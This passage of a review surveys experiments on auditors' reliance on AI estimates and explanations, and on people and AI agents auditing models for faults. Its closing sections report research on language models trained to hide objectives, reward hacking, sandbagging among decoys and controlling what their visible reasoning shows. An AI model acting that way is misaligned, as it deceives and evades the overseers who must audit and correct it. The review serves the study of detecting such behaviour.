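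Arnold and colleagues (2006) ran a larger experiment with 64 senior and 82 junior insolvency professionals, who deal with companies that cannot pay their debts. Participants used a fully working system to make a complex judgement, and were more likely to follow its recommendation when explanations were available. The junior staff made more use of general explanations available while they entered information. The senior staff made more use of explanations of the finished recommendation, and those who used them more also followed the recommendation more. Since participants chose which explanations to open, this last pattern may partly reflect differences between the people who opened more of them and those who opened fewer.

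The justifications in Ye and Johnson's experiment resemble those that language models now write, except that an expert system's builders could write its justifications alongside its rules. If auditors still respond most to justifications, they will be responding to the type of explanation that is hardest to confirm as faithful.

### When auditors discount evidence from AI

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give a computer's advice less weight than identical advice from a person. In a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people forecasting students' performance preferred their own predictions even after learning that an algorithm's were more accurate.

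In the loan-loss experiment in *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, audit seniors showed this aversion only when the bank's method was highly structured, meaning that it applied market data uniformly to every property. When the bank's loan officers had relied on their own judgement and various methods, the averages were $19.9 million with the AI system and $22.1 million with the specialists, but the difference was not significant.

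The seniors rated the bank's evidence higher when its method was more structured, whatever the source of the audit firm's evidence. But the higher rating led to smaller adjustments only when the audit firm's evidence came from AI. So the seniors gave AI evidence less weight when the bank's evidence looked orderly, rather than rejecting AI evidence in general. They did this even though the bank's property values, and the scope for bias in them, were the same in both versions.

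Only 4% of the seniors had worked with an AI system on an audit. Auditors must also document their reasons for a conclusion, and the summary of the AI system's method gave them little to cite against a client with detailed market data. More explanation might therefore help.

### A fuller explanation from a machine or a person

Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, tested that idea with 98 audit managers, who averaged about seven years' experience. Each manager reviewed the claims reserve of a fictional insurer. The company had set aside $560 million, while the audit firm's specialist estimated $588 million, so the reserve might have been $28 million too low. The two sides disagreed about travel after the COVID-19 pandemic, which affects claims because less travel means fewer car accidents. The company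 expected travel to stay 16% below its earlier level, and the specialist expected 10%.

The experiment had a two-by-two design. Some managers learned that the specialist was an AI system, and others that it was a group of human experts. Within each group, some read a brief memo that named the actuarial technique and stated the 10% assumption. The rest read a more specific memo that added five reasons for the assumption. One was that public transport use was still 35% below normal, which put more people into private cars. Another was that the number of daily air travellers had risen from about 109,000 to 1.2 million in a year.

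The managers then proposed an adjustment to the reserve. Commerford and Holman treated a larger adjustment as a sign of greater reliance on the specialist. The table gives the average adjustments in millions of dollars, with confidence intervals calculated from the published statistics.

| Source of the estimate | Brief memo | Specific memo | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
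| AI system | 12.76 | 16.66 | +3.90 | −2.1 to +9.9 |
| Human specialists | 19.20 | 15.74 | −3.46 | −9.6 to +2.7 |

As predicted, average reliance on the AI system rose with the specific memo and average reliance on the human specialists fell, leaving the two almost equal. But neither change was statistically significant by itself. The paper reports p-values of 0.10 for the AI system and 0.13 for the specialists, using one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed tests would give about 0.20 and 0.26. The evidence that the memo affected the two sources differently is somewhat stronger, with a two-tailed p of about 0.09.

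Commerford and Holman based their main conclusion on another test, which was significant (p = 0.04). It compared managers who had a brief memo from human specialists (weight +1) with those who had a brief memo from the AI system (weight −1), and gave everyone with a specific memo a weight of 0. The test shows that managers discounted AI evidence when the memo was brief, but it does not directly test whether a fuller explanation changed anything. A further check found no significant departure from the predicted pattern, but this is weak support because each group had only 23 to 28 managers. If the true effect on AI evidence is as large as the one observed, a study would need about 120 managers per group to detect it reliably.

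Individual managers' adjustments may also have been far from the averages. If adjustments were spread evenly between zero and $28 million, their standard deviation would be about $8.1 million. In the two AI groups it was about $11 million, which suggests that many managers proposed either very little or nearly the full amount. The specific memo may have led more managers to accept the estimate, rather than moving each manager a little closer to it. In the extreme case, where every manager proposed either nothing or $28 million, the share who accepted the AI system's estimate would have risen from 46% to 60%. Future studies should publish the full distribution of adjustments, because a firm would respond differently if its auditors were all somewhat reluctant than if they were split.

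### Why the fuller memo might have worked

Commerford and Holman propose that people fall back on simple cues, such as whether a source is human, when they have little information to think about. Managers with the specific memo showed some signs of thinking harder. They took longer, reported understanding the specialist's process better and used more words such as "how" and "what" when justifying their adjustments. These differences were small, with one-tailed p-values between 0.06 and 0.09.

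With the AI system, managers who read the specific memo also agreed more with its assumptions, by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. Those who agreed more proposed larger adjustments. However, they reported their agreement after proposing the adjustment, and someone who had just proposed adding $28 million to a reserve was unlikely to call the reasons for it poor.

Managers who read the specific memo rated its assumptions as more subjective when human specialists had written it (5.63 out of 7) than when it came from the AI system (4.29), although both versions gave the same five reasons. If that difference is real, even managers who read the specific memo judged the evidence partly by its source. They may have accepted the system's assumptions as objective because a machine had produced them.

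The memo's five reasons were about travel and did not describe how the system calculated its estimate. An auditor could check the air-travel figures against public records. The memo is therefore most like a written justification, and the result provides little evidence about feature attributions or counterfactuals. Because the researchers wrote the memo, the experiment cannot show how auditors would respond to a real model's account of its reasoning.

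The brief memo was itself an explanation, so no participants saw the AI's estimate without one. The experiment therefore cannot show what an explanation adds.

### Visible calculations and a sense of ownership

An auditor may also accept a calculation more readily after seeing it or contributing to it. In *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance*, Holmstrom (2021) tested both possibilities with senior auditors from two of the four largest firms. The auditors used an independent estimate of a company's warranty costs to judge whether the company's own figure was too low.

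Some auditors received the estimate from a predictive model in a data analytics tool that displayed only the inputs and the result, while others received it from an Excel calculation they could follow from start to finish. Some auditors chose one critical input themselves, while others learned that their team had already chosen it. Choosing the input increased their psychological ownership, the feeling that the estimate was theirs. Holmstrom measured reliance by how likely the auditors thought it was that the company's figure was misstated.

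Across all participants, neither seeing the calculation nor choosing an input clearly affected reliance on the estimate. Only auditors with experience of the task showed the predicted pattern. They relied on the estimate least when they could not see the calculation and had not chosen an input, but choosing an input made up for not seeing the calculation.

Holmstrom examined experience after the main analysis had shown no effect, so this result needs a new study to confirm it. The result is plausible because an auditor who knows nothing about warranties may learn little from seeing the formula. The design also varied familiarity along with visibility, since the visible calculation came in a familiar spreadsheet and the hidden one in a less familiar tool.

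Ownership may also lead an auditor who has chosen an input to defend the result when that input is wrong. The experiment could not detect this effect because Holmstrom's estimate always indicated that the company's figure was too low.

### Learning algorithms and threatened skills

Auditors' reliance can change without any change in the explanation. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford (2023) asked 100 experienced auditors to review an oil and gas company that had written down the value of a drilling patent by $13.2 million. The audit firm's system indicated a further write-down of $10.5 million. Some auditors learned that the system's algorithms adapted to new information, and others that the algorithms were fixed. They also saw natural gas price forecasts that either diverged widely or stayed close together.

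When the forecasts diverged, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $6.59 million with the learning algorithm and $4.97 million with the fixed one (one-tailed p = 0.06). When the forecasts were similar, the average adjustment was larger with the fixed algorithm, but the difference was not significant. In a second experiment, 145 people with business degrees estimated the patent's value before and after seeing the system's estimate. They too gave more weight to a learning algorithm when uncertainty was high.

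A learning algorithm is usually harder to inspect than a fixed one, so this result counts against the idea that auditors mainly want transparency. Preferring an adaptive system may be sensible when conditions are changing, but the auditors saw no record of either system's accuracy, and the researchers had tried to make both sound equally credible. A firm could therefore influence how much its auditors rely on a tool by choosing which of its features to mention. Gies Business (2025), the school where Ulla works, announced the published version with the headline "Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises", although the auditors' adjustments measured their reliance, not their stated trust.

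Auditors may also resist AI because it makes them feel less competent. *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes two experiments by Mark Peecher, Sebastian Stirnkorb and colleagues with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Just before an audit case, some auditors wrote about their weakest professional skill and others about their strongest. A human specialist then gave advice that relied either more or less on AI. The specialist always reached the same conclusion, the researchers explain in an article for the Illinois CPA Society (ICPAS, 2026).

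Auditors who had thought about their weakest skills, which often included digital ones, gave less weight to advice that relied heavily on AI. They also considered the specialist less competent, a reaction that an earlier version of the paper, *Coping with changing skill requirements*, calls defensive. Auditors who had thought about their strengths did not discount the advice in this way. The second experiment added a neutral group who wrote about their journey to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than this group did.

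The experiments did not vary the explanation, but they suggest that an explanation may not remove all of the resistance. An auditor who feels threatened by AI could read a detailed justification and still look for reasons to dismiss it. The researchers tested the writing exercise only with good advice. The exercise could also do harm, because auditors who feel more secure might accept bad advice more readily too.

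The size of the adjustments gives a rough comparison of these influences. The table shows the average share of the AI system's proposed correction that auditors adopted, with two-tailed p-values.

| What changed | Share before | Share after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's method: structured to less structured | 40% | 71% | under 0.001 |
| AI system's memo: brief to specific | 46% | 60% | 0.20 |
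| Algorithm: fixed to learning, forecasts diverging | 47% | 63% | 0.12 |
| Algorithm: fixed to learning, forecasts similar | 64% | 55% | 0.37 |

The cases and participants differed, so small differences between rows mean little. The only clear change came from the client's side of the dispute. An audit firm that wants to understand why its staff discount a model should therefore examine the evidence they weigh against it as well as the model's explanations.

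### What auditors think of explanations for journal entries

Experiments with invented AI systems do not show how auditors respond to the output of real explanation methods. In *XAI in the Audit Domain*, Gnoss, Schultz and Tropmann-Frick (2022) collected auditors' opinions of this kind of output. Their model was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each journal entry and then tries to reconstruct it. Entries that it reconstructs badly are unusual and may deserve attention. They trained the model on real data from a food company and examined 6,643 entries in one revenue account.

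Standard explanation methods do not work well on an autoencoder, because its output is a reconstructed entry rather than a verdict on whether the entry is suspicious. The researchers therefore used verdicts derived from that output to train three simpler or more conventional models, and explained those models instead. Nine auditors ranked 19 attributes of a journal entry by how much each mattered for finding suspicious entries, and compared their ranking with the three explanations.

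On average, the auditors rated how well the explanations matched their expectations at only 3 out of 7, but they said the explanations gave them new insights. For example, the methods gave high importance to technical codes in which people find it hard to see patterns. The auditors were also surprised that some of the most common values, not only rare ones, counted as suspicious. They considered explanations necessary for using such models in practice, but wanted to specify which attributes the model should prioritise.

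A mismatch with expectations could mean that the model had found something auditors miss, or that the explanation was wrong. A wrong explanation is a real possibility here, because each method ranked a different attribute first, and one gave no importance to a posting code that the other two ranked highly. All three explained a substitute for the autoencoder, so they could be accurate about the substitute and wrong about the original. To tell whether the model had found something or the explanation was wrong, the auditors would have had to follow up some of the flagged entries, but the study recorded only their opinions.

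### Acceptance and appropriate reliance

Most of these experiments measured whether auditors moved towards advice that the case presented as sound, so they cannot show whether auditors relied on it appropriately. In the insurance case, neither the company's forecast of travel nor the specialist's was known to be right, so an average adjustment of $16.66 million is not necessarily better than one of $12.76 million. The loan-loss case gives more reason to prefer larger adjustments, because the bank had used only the two most favourable of three price indices.

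The AI system and the human specialists provided identical evidence, so treating them alike is a sign of consistency, but consistent auditors can still be wrong. If the specialist's estimate had contained a serious error, the specific memo might have led managers to accept it equally from both sources.

US inspectors have criticised auditors for disregarding contrary evidence from specialists and for relying on specialists without understanding their assumptions. Some regulators have also warned that auditors may rely too much on new technology. An explanation that makes auditors more willing to accept any model output would address the first problem but worsen the other two.

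A newer experiment comes closer to what is needed. In *The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection*, Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026) plan to vary both whether a fraud-detection system explains its outputs and whether it is accurate. However, they plan to measure trust, so the results may show whether people report less trust in the inaccurate system, but not whether they reject its mistakes.

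### The experiment that is missing

With a few changes, the insurance case could become a test of appropriate reliance. Practising auditors would review one of two versions of the same $588 million estimate. In the sound version, the reserve really is $28 million too low. In the flawed version, the whole difference comes from cancelled policies that the AI system counted by mistake. The client's records contain a list of cancellations that would reveal the mistake.

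Some auditors would see only the estimate (the AI-only condition), and others would also see an explanation. The invented averages below compare two explanations, one that argues persuasively for the estimate and one that identifies the policies behind it.

| What auditors see | Adjustment, sound estimate | Adjustment, flawed estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | $13m | $12m | $1m |
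| Persuasive explanation | $17m | $17m | $0m |
| Explanation that identifies the policies | $18m | $7m | $11m |

An experiment with only the sound estimate would rate the two explanations almost equally, because both raise the adjustment by $4 million or $5 million. Including the flawed estimate shows that the persuasive one also makes auditors accept a mistake. The main result would be:

benefit of explanation = (sound − flawed, with explanation) − (sound − flawed, estimate only)

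Here that gives −$1 million for the persuasive explanation and +$10 million for the other.

The adjustment alone does not show why an auditor rejected the flawed estimate, because some auditors would reject any estimate from an AI system. Each auditor should therefore write down the next test they would perform, the document they need and the result that would change their mind before proposing a figure. The researchers would then supply the document and ask for a final adjustment. Assessors who do not know which explanation the auditor saw would judge whether the test could have exposed the error.

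The study should also include errors that the explanation does not reveal. For example, a list of the policies the system used would not show whether it had missed a whole class of claims.

Each auditor would need to review several estimates, because groups of about 25 with one case each are too small. The managers in Commerford and Holman's study spent a median of 23 minutes on one case, so eight unrelated cases would take about three hours. Using several estimates from one company would save time, because auditors would read the background only once. It would also let the researchers calculate RAIR and RSR for errors that have a definite right answer, if auditors first give their own view.

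### How audit firms approve AI tools

Whether an auditor accepts one estimate is a separate matter from adoption, the firm's decision to use the model at all.

FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes how the six largest UK audit firms decide whether audit teams can use automated tools, some of which use AI. Most of the tools come from a firm's global network or its own UK developers. Before teams can use a widely shared tool, a central group certifies that it works as intended and produces reliable output. Specialists in audit methods usually have to approve it too, and many firms try it out on selected audits first. Teams that build a tool for a single audit generally have to assess it themselves.

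The FRC's listed certification criteria cover the tool, its data, its controls and the available training, but they include no test of whether auditors make better decisions with the tool. A model that produces the expected output could pass even if auditors misread that output or accept its occasional mistakes. Only two of the six firms recorded a tool's limitations in the certification form, while others said they covered them in training or guidance.

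The firms accepted that their procedures might not deal with the particular risks of AI, and were planning changes. The FRC suggested that they consider, among other things, whether auditors can interpret and explain a tool's output. At that time, the firms were using generative AI for chatbots and other general assistance, not for assessing risks or gathering evidence.

After a tool was approved, the firms mainly counted how many teams used it if it was one of the more popular ones, often to manage software licences. One firm compared usage with targets. None formally measured how its tools affected audit quality, though they hoped to develop a way to do so. The firms gave these answers in spring 2024, and their monitoring may have improved since.

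The FRC (2025) said that AI tools have "significant potential to enhance audit quality" when it announced the review and its first guidance on AI. This is still an expectation, because there are no measurements from the firms to confirm it.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) gives explanations a fairly narrow role. It separates the risk that an AI tool's output is wrong from the risk that an auditor misuses correct output, and lists explained outputs among the remedies for misinterpretation. For example, an auditor might mistake a tool's summary of the leases in a set of contracts for a summary of everything in them and miss other obligations. A clear statement of what the tool looked for could prevent this.

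The FRC also suggests showing the chain of thought that led to an output, with references to the information considered. The references are more useful because an auditor can check them. Earlier research on unfaithful reasoning found that a language model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

The FRC relies more on system design, testing, training and human review than on explanations to catch wrong output. In one of its examples, a tool summarises a company's board minutes and cites the passages it used. The auditor must still read the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate. This protects against omissions that no explanation would reveal, but it limits how much time the tool can save. The guidance allows lighter review when a tool performs consistently well in tests, so firms will need to know how often auditors catch the mistakes that remain.

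In a qualitative study, firms told Seethamraju and Hecimovic that they were ready to deal with automation bias and the loss of skills by controlling how they introduce AI tools, making the tools visible and training junior auditors. These precautions are reasonable, but being ready to take them does not show that they work.

The FRC now says that monitoring a tool's performance, including its effect on audit quality, may provide valuable information. It does not explain how, but firms already have some of what they need. When a firm releases a tool to a few teams before full certification, those teams often also carry out the full traditional procedure. The firm could randomly assign some of them to see explanations and compare their conclusions with the traditional results. Some firms also have forms for tools built for a single audit, with a section for the follow-up procedures that an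 output prompted. If auditors completed the same section for shared tools, firms could see whether an explanation led them to a useful test or only made them more willing to accept the result.

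## Auditors who examine a model

Before a bank uses a model to grade loans, or an audit firm certifies a tool, someone has to examine the model itself and decide whether to approve it, reject it or require a repair. In theory, explanations can make this work much faster. In some experiments they also made people more suspicious of flawed models, but few of those experiments recorded a final decision or checked whether people became more suspicious of sound models too.

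### Scoring an audit

Reliance measures such as RAIR and RSR do not apply to examiners, because examiners are not following the model's advice. Researchers need a set of models, some known to be sound and some with a planted defect. They can then count the defects found, the sound models wrongly rejected (false alarms), and the correct final verdicts. They should also record the time spent and the number of queries (inputs the examiner sends to the model to see its output). The number of queries matters partly because an audit that needs many of them can reveal enough to copy the model, as *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) points out.

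In the invented example below, a bank's validators examine 40 versions of a loan model, ten of which improperly use the borrower's postcode.

| | Test results only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Defective models rejected | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Sound models rejected (false alarms) | 3 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Correct verdicts | 32 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Hours per model | 6 | 4 |
| Queries per model | 400 | 150 |

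With explanations, the validators caught three more defective models but rejected six more sound ones, so fewer of their verdicts were right. Leaving aside the time saved, the explanations are worth having only if missing a defective model does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a sound one. A study that included only defective models would have shown detection rising from 50% to 80% but not the increase in false alarms.

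An examiner who requires a repair also has to identify the right defect. If a validator sends a model back because of how it treats old appraisals, but the fault involves the postcode, the validator was right to send it back, but it will probably return with the same fault.

### What a single counterfactual can reveal

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) works out mathematically how much different explanations reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. In its set-up, the auditor wants to know whether a company's model is sensitive to one feature, meaning that a change in that feature alone can change the output. The company keeps the model secret, but for each input the auditor sends, it honestly returns the model's output and an explanation.

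Without explanations, the auditor can send random pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature. A single pair with different outputs proves that the feature matters, but such pairs may be rare:

chance of finding one = 1 − (1 − share of pairs that differ)^(number of pairs)

If 1% of pairs differ, the auditor needs about 300 pairs, or 600 queries, for a 95% chance of finding one.

A counterfactual explanation can reduce this to one query if the model is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a secret model approves a loan if:

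4 × income + 3 × neighbourhood score ≥ 50

Income is in tens of thousands of dollars. The neighbourhood score runs from 0 to 10 and depends on the postcode. The auditor does not know the weights and wants to find out whether the weight on the neighbourhood score is zero.

1. The auditor asks about an applicant with an income of 5 and a neighbourhood score of 5. The total is 35, so the model refuses the loan.
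2. With outputs alone, the auditor might try again with a neighbourhood score of 9. The total is 47 and the model still refuses, so the auditor might wrongly conclude that the neighbourhood does not matter.
3. With a counterfactual, the company's first reply also includes the nearest applicant whom the model would approve, measured in a straight line. This applicant has an income of 7.4 and a neighbourhood score of 6.8, for a total of exactly 50.
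4. The auditor subtracts the original applicant from the new one. Income rose by 2.4 and the neighbourhood score by 1.8. Because the neighbourhood score changed, the model must use it.

The method works because a straight line separates the approvals from the refusals, and the shortest route to a straight line meets it at a right angle. The changes along that route are proportional to the weights, and 2.4 to 1.8 is the same ratio as 4 to 3. If the neighbourhood's weight were zero, the shortest route would change income alone. The same reasoning holds for any number of features, so one query is always enough.

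The proof depends on the company returning the nearest counterfactual. A tool designed to change as few inputs as possible would instead report that the applicant would have been approved with an income of 8.75. That is true, and simpler for the applicant, but it doesn't show the auditor that the neighbourhood affects the decision. The proof also covers only linear models. If the boundary between approvals and refusals is curved, one counterfactual describes only the part of the boundary near that applicant.

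Yadav and colleagues also analysed anchors, which are rules describing a region where the output stays the same. For the applicant above, an anchor might state that the model refuses anyone whose income and neighbourhood score are both 5 or less. This is correct, but it would also be correct for a model that ignored the neighbourhood and required an income of 8. In the worst case, an anchor covers only inputs whose output the auditor could have inferred anyway. The number of queries then grows about as fast as it would without explanations, roughly in proportion to:

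number of features × log(1 ÷ smallest share of differing pairs the auditor wants to detect)

On standard datasets, typical anchors were more informative than this and significantly reduced the number of queries. For decision trees, the explanation is the path of rules that led to the output. The auditor may need as many queries as the tree has nodes, but usually needs considerably fewer.

### Earlier experiments on unfairness and hidden faults

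The auditor in these proofs is an algorithm that never misreads an explanation. Between 2019 and 2022, several experiments tested how people used explanations to find faults. The models were small by current standards, but people may still make the same mistakes.

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 crowd workers to judge a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions, two of which would have been different if the defendant had been of another race. Participants rated those two less fair. The difference tended to be larger with explanations of the individual case, such as a statement that changing the defendant's race would change the prediction, than with explanations of the model as a whole.

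That statement lowered ratings only among people who already considered it unfair to use race, and about a third of participants did not consider it unfair. Examiners therefore need to agree on a standard of fairness before they see any explanations. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show that any type of explanation helped. Participants may also have been objecting to weak predictions rather than racial bias, because the model was only about 52% confident in the predictions that depended on race. Someone who learned that just six of ten identical defendants had reoffended might have given a lower rating for that reason.

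In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine-learning practitioners a bird classifier with planted faults and a tool that offered several types of explanation. The classifier recognised Gila woodpeckers by the cactus they sat on, because every training photograph of the species contained one. Two-thirds of the practitioners found faults. On average, they identified 3.5 faults and suitable remedies.

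The practitioners concentrated on wrong predictions, however, and seldom looked for faults behind correct ones unless the researchers prompted them. A model might label a woodpecker correctly only because the bird is on a cactus, and the error appears only when the bird sits somewhere else. Some practitioners also diagnosed faults that did not exist. They assumed that whatever the model had used in its correct predictions must be relevant, so they blamed its wrong predictions on any feature that differed. This study also had no comparison group that worked without explanations.

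*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) included both a group without explanations and a sound model. Its 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The defective version relied on a spurious feature, something in the image that had nothing to do with the breed. The researchers warned one group that such features might be present and did not warn the other. The table gives the median ratings.

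| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap of important pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every type of explanation lowered the median rating of the defective model from 4 to 3, so people were less enthusiastic about it but did not reject it. Only people who had received the warning and were shown the importance of named concepts leaned towards rejecting it. The training images lowered the ratings of the sound and defective models equally, so they seem to have made people warier in general. People who saw heatmaps or concepts rated the defective model a point below the sound one, which suggests that these explanations carried some useful information,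 although medians are a coarse measure.

Adebayo and colleagues also measured false alarms, using models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays. They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only a hospital's tag in the image. When the model relied on the tag, the similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the heatmap method. When the model did not rely on the tag, it was between 0.46 and 0.61. So an examiner who sees the tag highlighted can't conclude that the model uses it. The method with the highest score for detection also had the highest score for false alarms.

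*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a measure that applies to all types of explanation and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting spurious features that nobody knew about. Even if an explanation contains this information, an examiner still has to notice it.

### Recent experiments on biased models

Newer studies show that the design of an explanation affects how much bias people see. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants examined seven decisions by a loan model that favoured men. One pair of applicants differed only in sex, and the model approved only one of them. Different groups saw different displays of the reasons for the decisions, including SHAP and LIME charts.

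People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28), apparently because they noticed more bias. Lower trust is a good result when the model is biased. People understood the model best with LIME charts. They understood it much less well, but trusted it most, with graphs that showed how the output would change with each feature and left them to infer which features mattered.

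Kaufman and colleagues then changed the model and the displays separately. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing only the display, so that people perceived less bias in the same model, raised it by 0.19. An examiner's impression of fairness therefore depends partly on the display. Participants rated models but did not have to approve or reject them, and most of the experiments used only the biased model, so the results provide little evidence about how often examiners would wrongly flag a fair model as biased.

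Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to an audit in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. They gave 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard showing four fairness measures for a system that suggests vacancies. Each participant chose an attribute, such as age, and tried to name the group that the system treated worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 were right, 14 were wrong and 14 gave an unclear answer, usually naming the attribute instead of the group. The employees did no better than the job seekers.

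Participants who spent longer on the task were more likely to be right, but those who understood the measures better were not. The dashboard displayed the scores so plainly that people could identify the worst group without knowing what the scores meant. The median participant scored 43% on a test of how the dashboard worked, taken after using it. Participants' sense of understanding correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and more strongly with how familiar they had felt with fairness measures beforehand (0.51).

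After finding the worst group, an examiner has to know why it does badly in order to require a repair. Verheyden and colleagues' dashboard included a graph of how the attributes were related to help with this, but only ten participants used it when looking for a cause. Seven called the graph the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them had used it to look for a cause. The researchers suggest building short comprehension questions into such tools. For example, a validator might have to predict whether a change will raise or lower a score before signing the report.

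Automatic scores for explanations cannot reliably replace tests with people. In a small study of hate-speech detectors, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found signs that people interpreted explanations differently from the paper's automatic method for finding bias.

### When AI agents assist the auditor

Generative AI is harder to audit because it can fail in so many ways. Park, Barreto and colleagues asked 71 university students to find failures in a shopping assistant for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (September 2026). Most had no experience of such work. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with AI agents that suggested tests, flagged possible failures and drafted the report. About half the students worked with the agents first.

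| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 248 | 310 |
| Tests that produced the intended failure | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Tests that students rated as high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

The agents helped students find more problems, although 35 of the 71 students found none in either condition. Students' own tests also succeeded more often when the agents were available (12.9%, compared with 4.4%), perhaps because the students learned from the agents' suggestions.

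The students' judgement of what they had found is less reassuring. The agent that looked for failures flagged 275 of the 310 tests, and students recorded the same type of failure as the agent on 264 of them. Only 51 tests counted as successes, so students recorded the agent's diagnosis for at least 213 tests that had not produced the intended failure. Some of these may have been real failures of another kind, but students also complained that the agent flagged harmless answers. Another agent drafted 160 reports, and students submitted 150 of them unchanged. One student said of working with the agents, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

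High agreement alone does not prove that the students gave in to the agent. A sequential protocol would have shown how often they changed their own diagnosis to match the agent's.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail. The practitioners wanted to know which areas the audit had covered and whether they could reproduce a failure after a repair, and they wanted to evaluate the auditing agents too. A bank that uses such agents to examine a loan model would have to validate both the agents and the model.

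### Looking for hidden behaviour in language models

Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, might give auditors evidence that is missing from the model's answers. In 2025 Anthropic ran a blind exercise with a language model that its trainers had secretly taught to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show which tools helped, and nobody can repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer.

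*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder exercise, in which auditors looked for models that concealed their abilities among harmless decoys. They judged one of five models correctly at first and two of five later, whereas approving all five would have been right for three.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator so that they could compare tools repeatedly. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best results, between 51.6% and 58.0%, came from tools that used another language model to produce many varied prompts, without looking inside the model being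 audited.

Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against revealing their behaviour. One tool, meant to make the models more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often led models to report faults they did not have, and the investigator then pursued false leads.

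The investigator sometimes had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model wrote programs that passed the specific tests set for them without solving the underlying problem. A sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool, pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked only general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Similarly, participants in the experiments with people missed an error they could have found from the information in front of them.

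The benchmark is a good test of finding flaws but not of reaching verdicts. Every model had something to find, and the investigator could make ten guesses per model. One match was enough, so an investigator with nine wrong guesses and one right one would get full marks.

### Whether the tools change the verdict

A tool can change an auditor's verdict or only the auditor's confidence in it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 70% chance that a model is defective and decides to reject it. An explanation then raises that estimate to 95%. The verdict stays the same, but it will now be harder to convince the auditor that the model is sound if it is. Studies should therefore record the verdict and the stated probability of a defect before and after the auditor uses the tool.

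*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this, again with an AI in place of a human auditor. The AI read a conversation with a language model and estimated the probability that a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. It could consult one of three interpretability tools, all of which had helped to find hidden behaviour in earlier exercises.

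None of the tools made the AI's predictions more accurate. Their output changed its answers, but the improvements and the new mistakes cancelled out. The output usually included descriptions of both the altered part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. In one tool's output, an explicit causal statement appeared for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour. The result was the same with two predictors from other companies.

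Earlier successes may have depended on how researchers created the hidden behaviours, because narrow training on one behaviour can leave clear traces inside a model. Karvonen and colleagues instead studied behaviours that had arisen naturally. A human expert might also interpret the tools' output better than the AI did. The evidence so far suggests that these tools can change an auditor's mind without improving the auditor's judgement.

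### Checks an auditor can make

Reading the model's own reasoning is no longer a safe alternative. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. So if a model's reasoning never mentions a borrower's postcode, that is weak evidence that the model did not use it. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, so auditors should still read it for leads and then test those leads.

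The most direct test is to change the input and run the model again. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a language model was explaining a short program that produced random numbers from 2 to 11. The model said the range was 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the program's two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs about $1 to $2.

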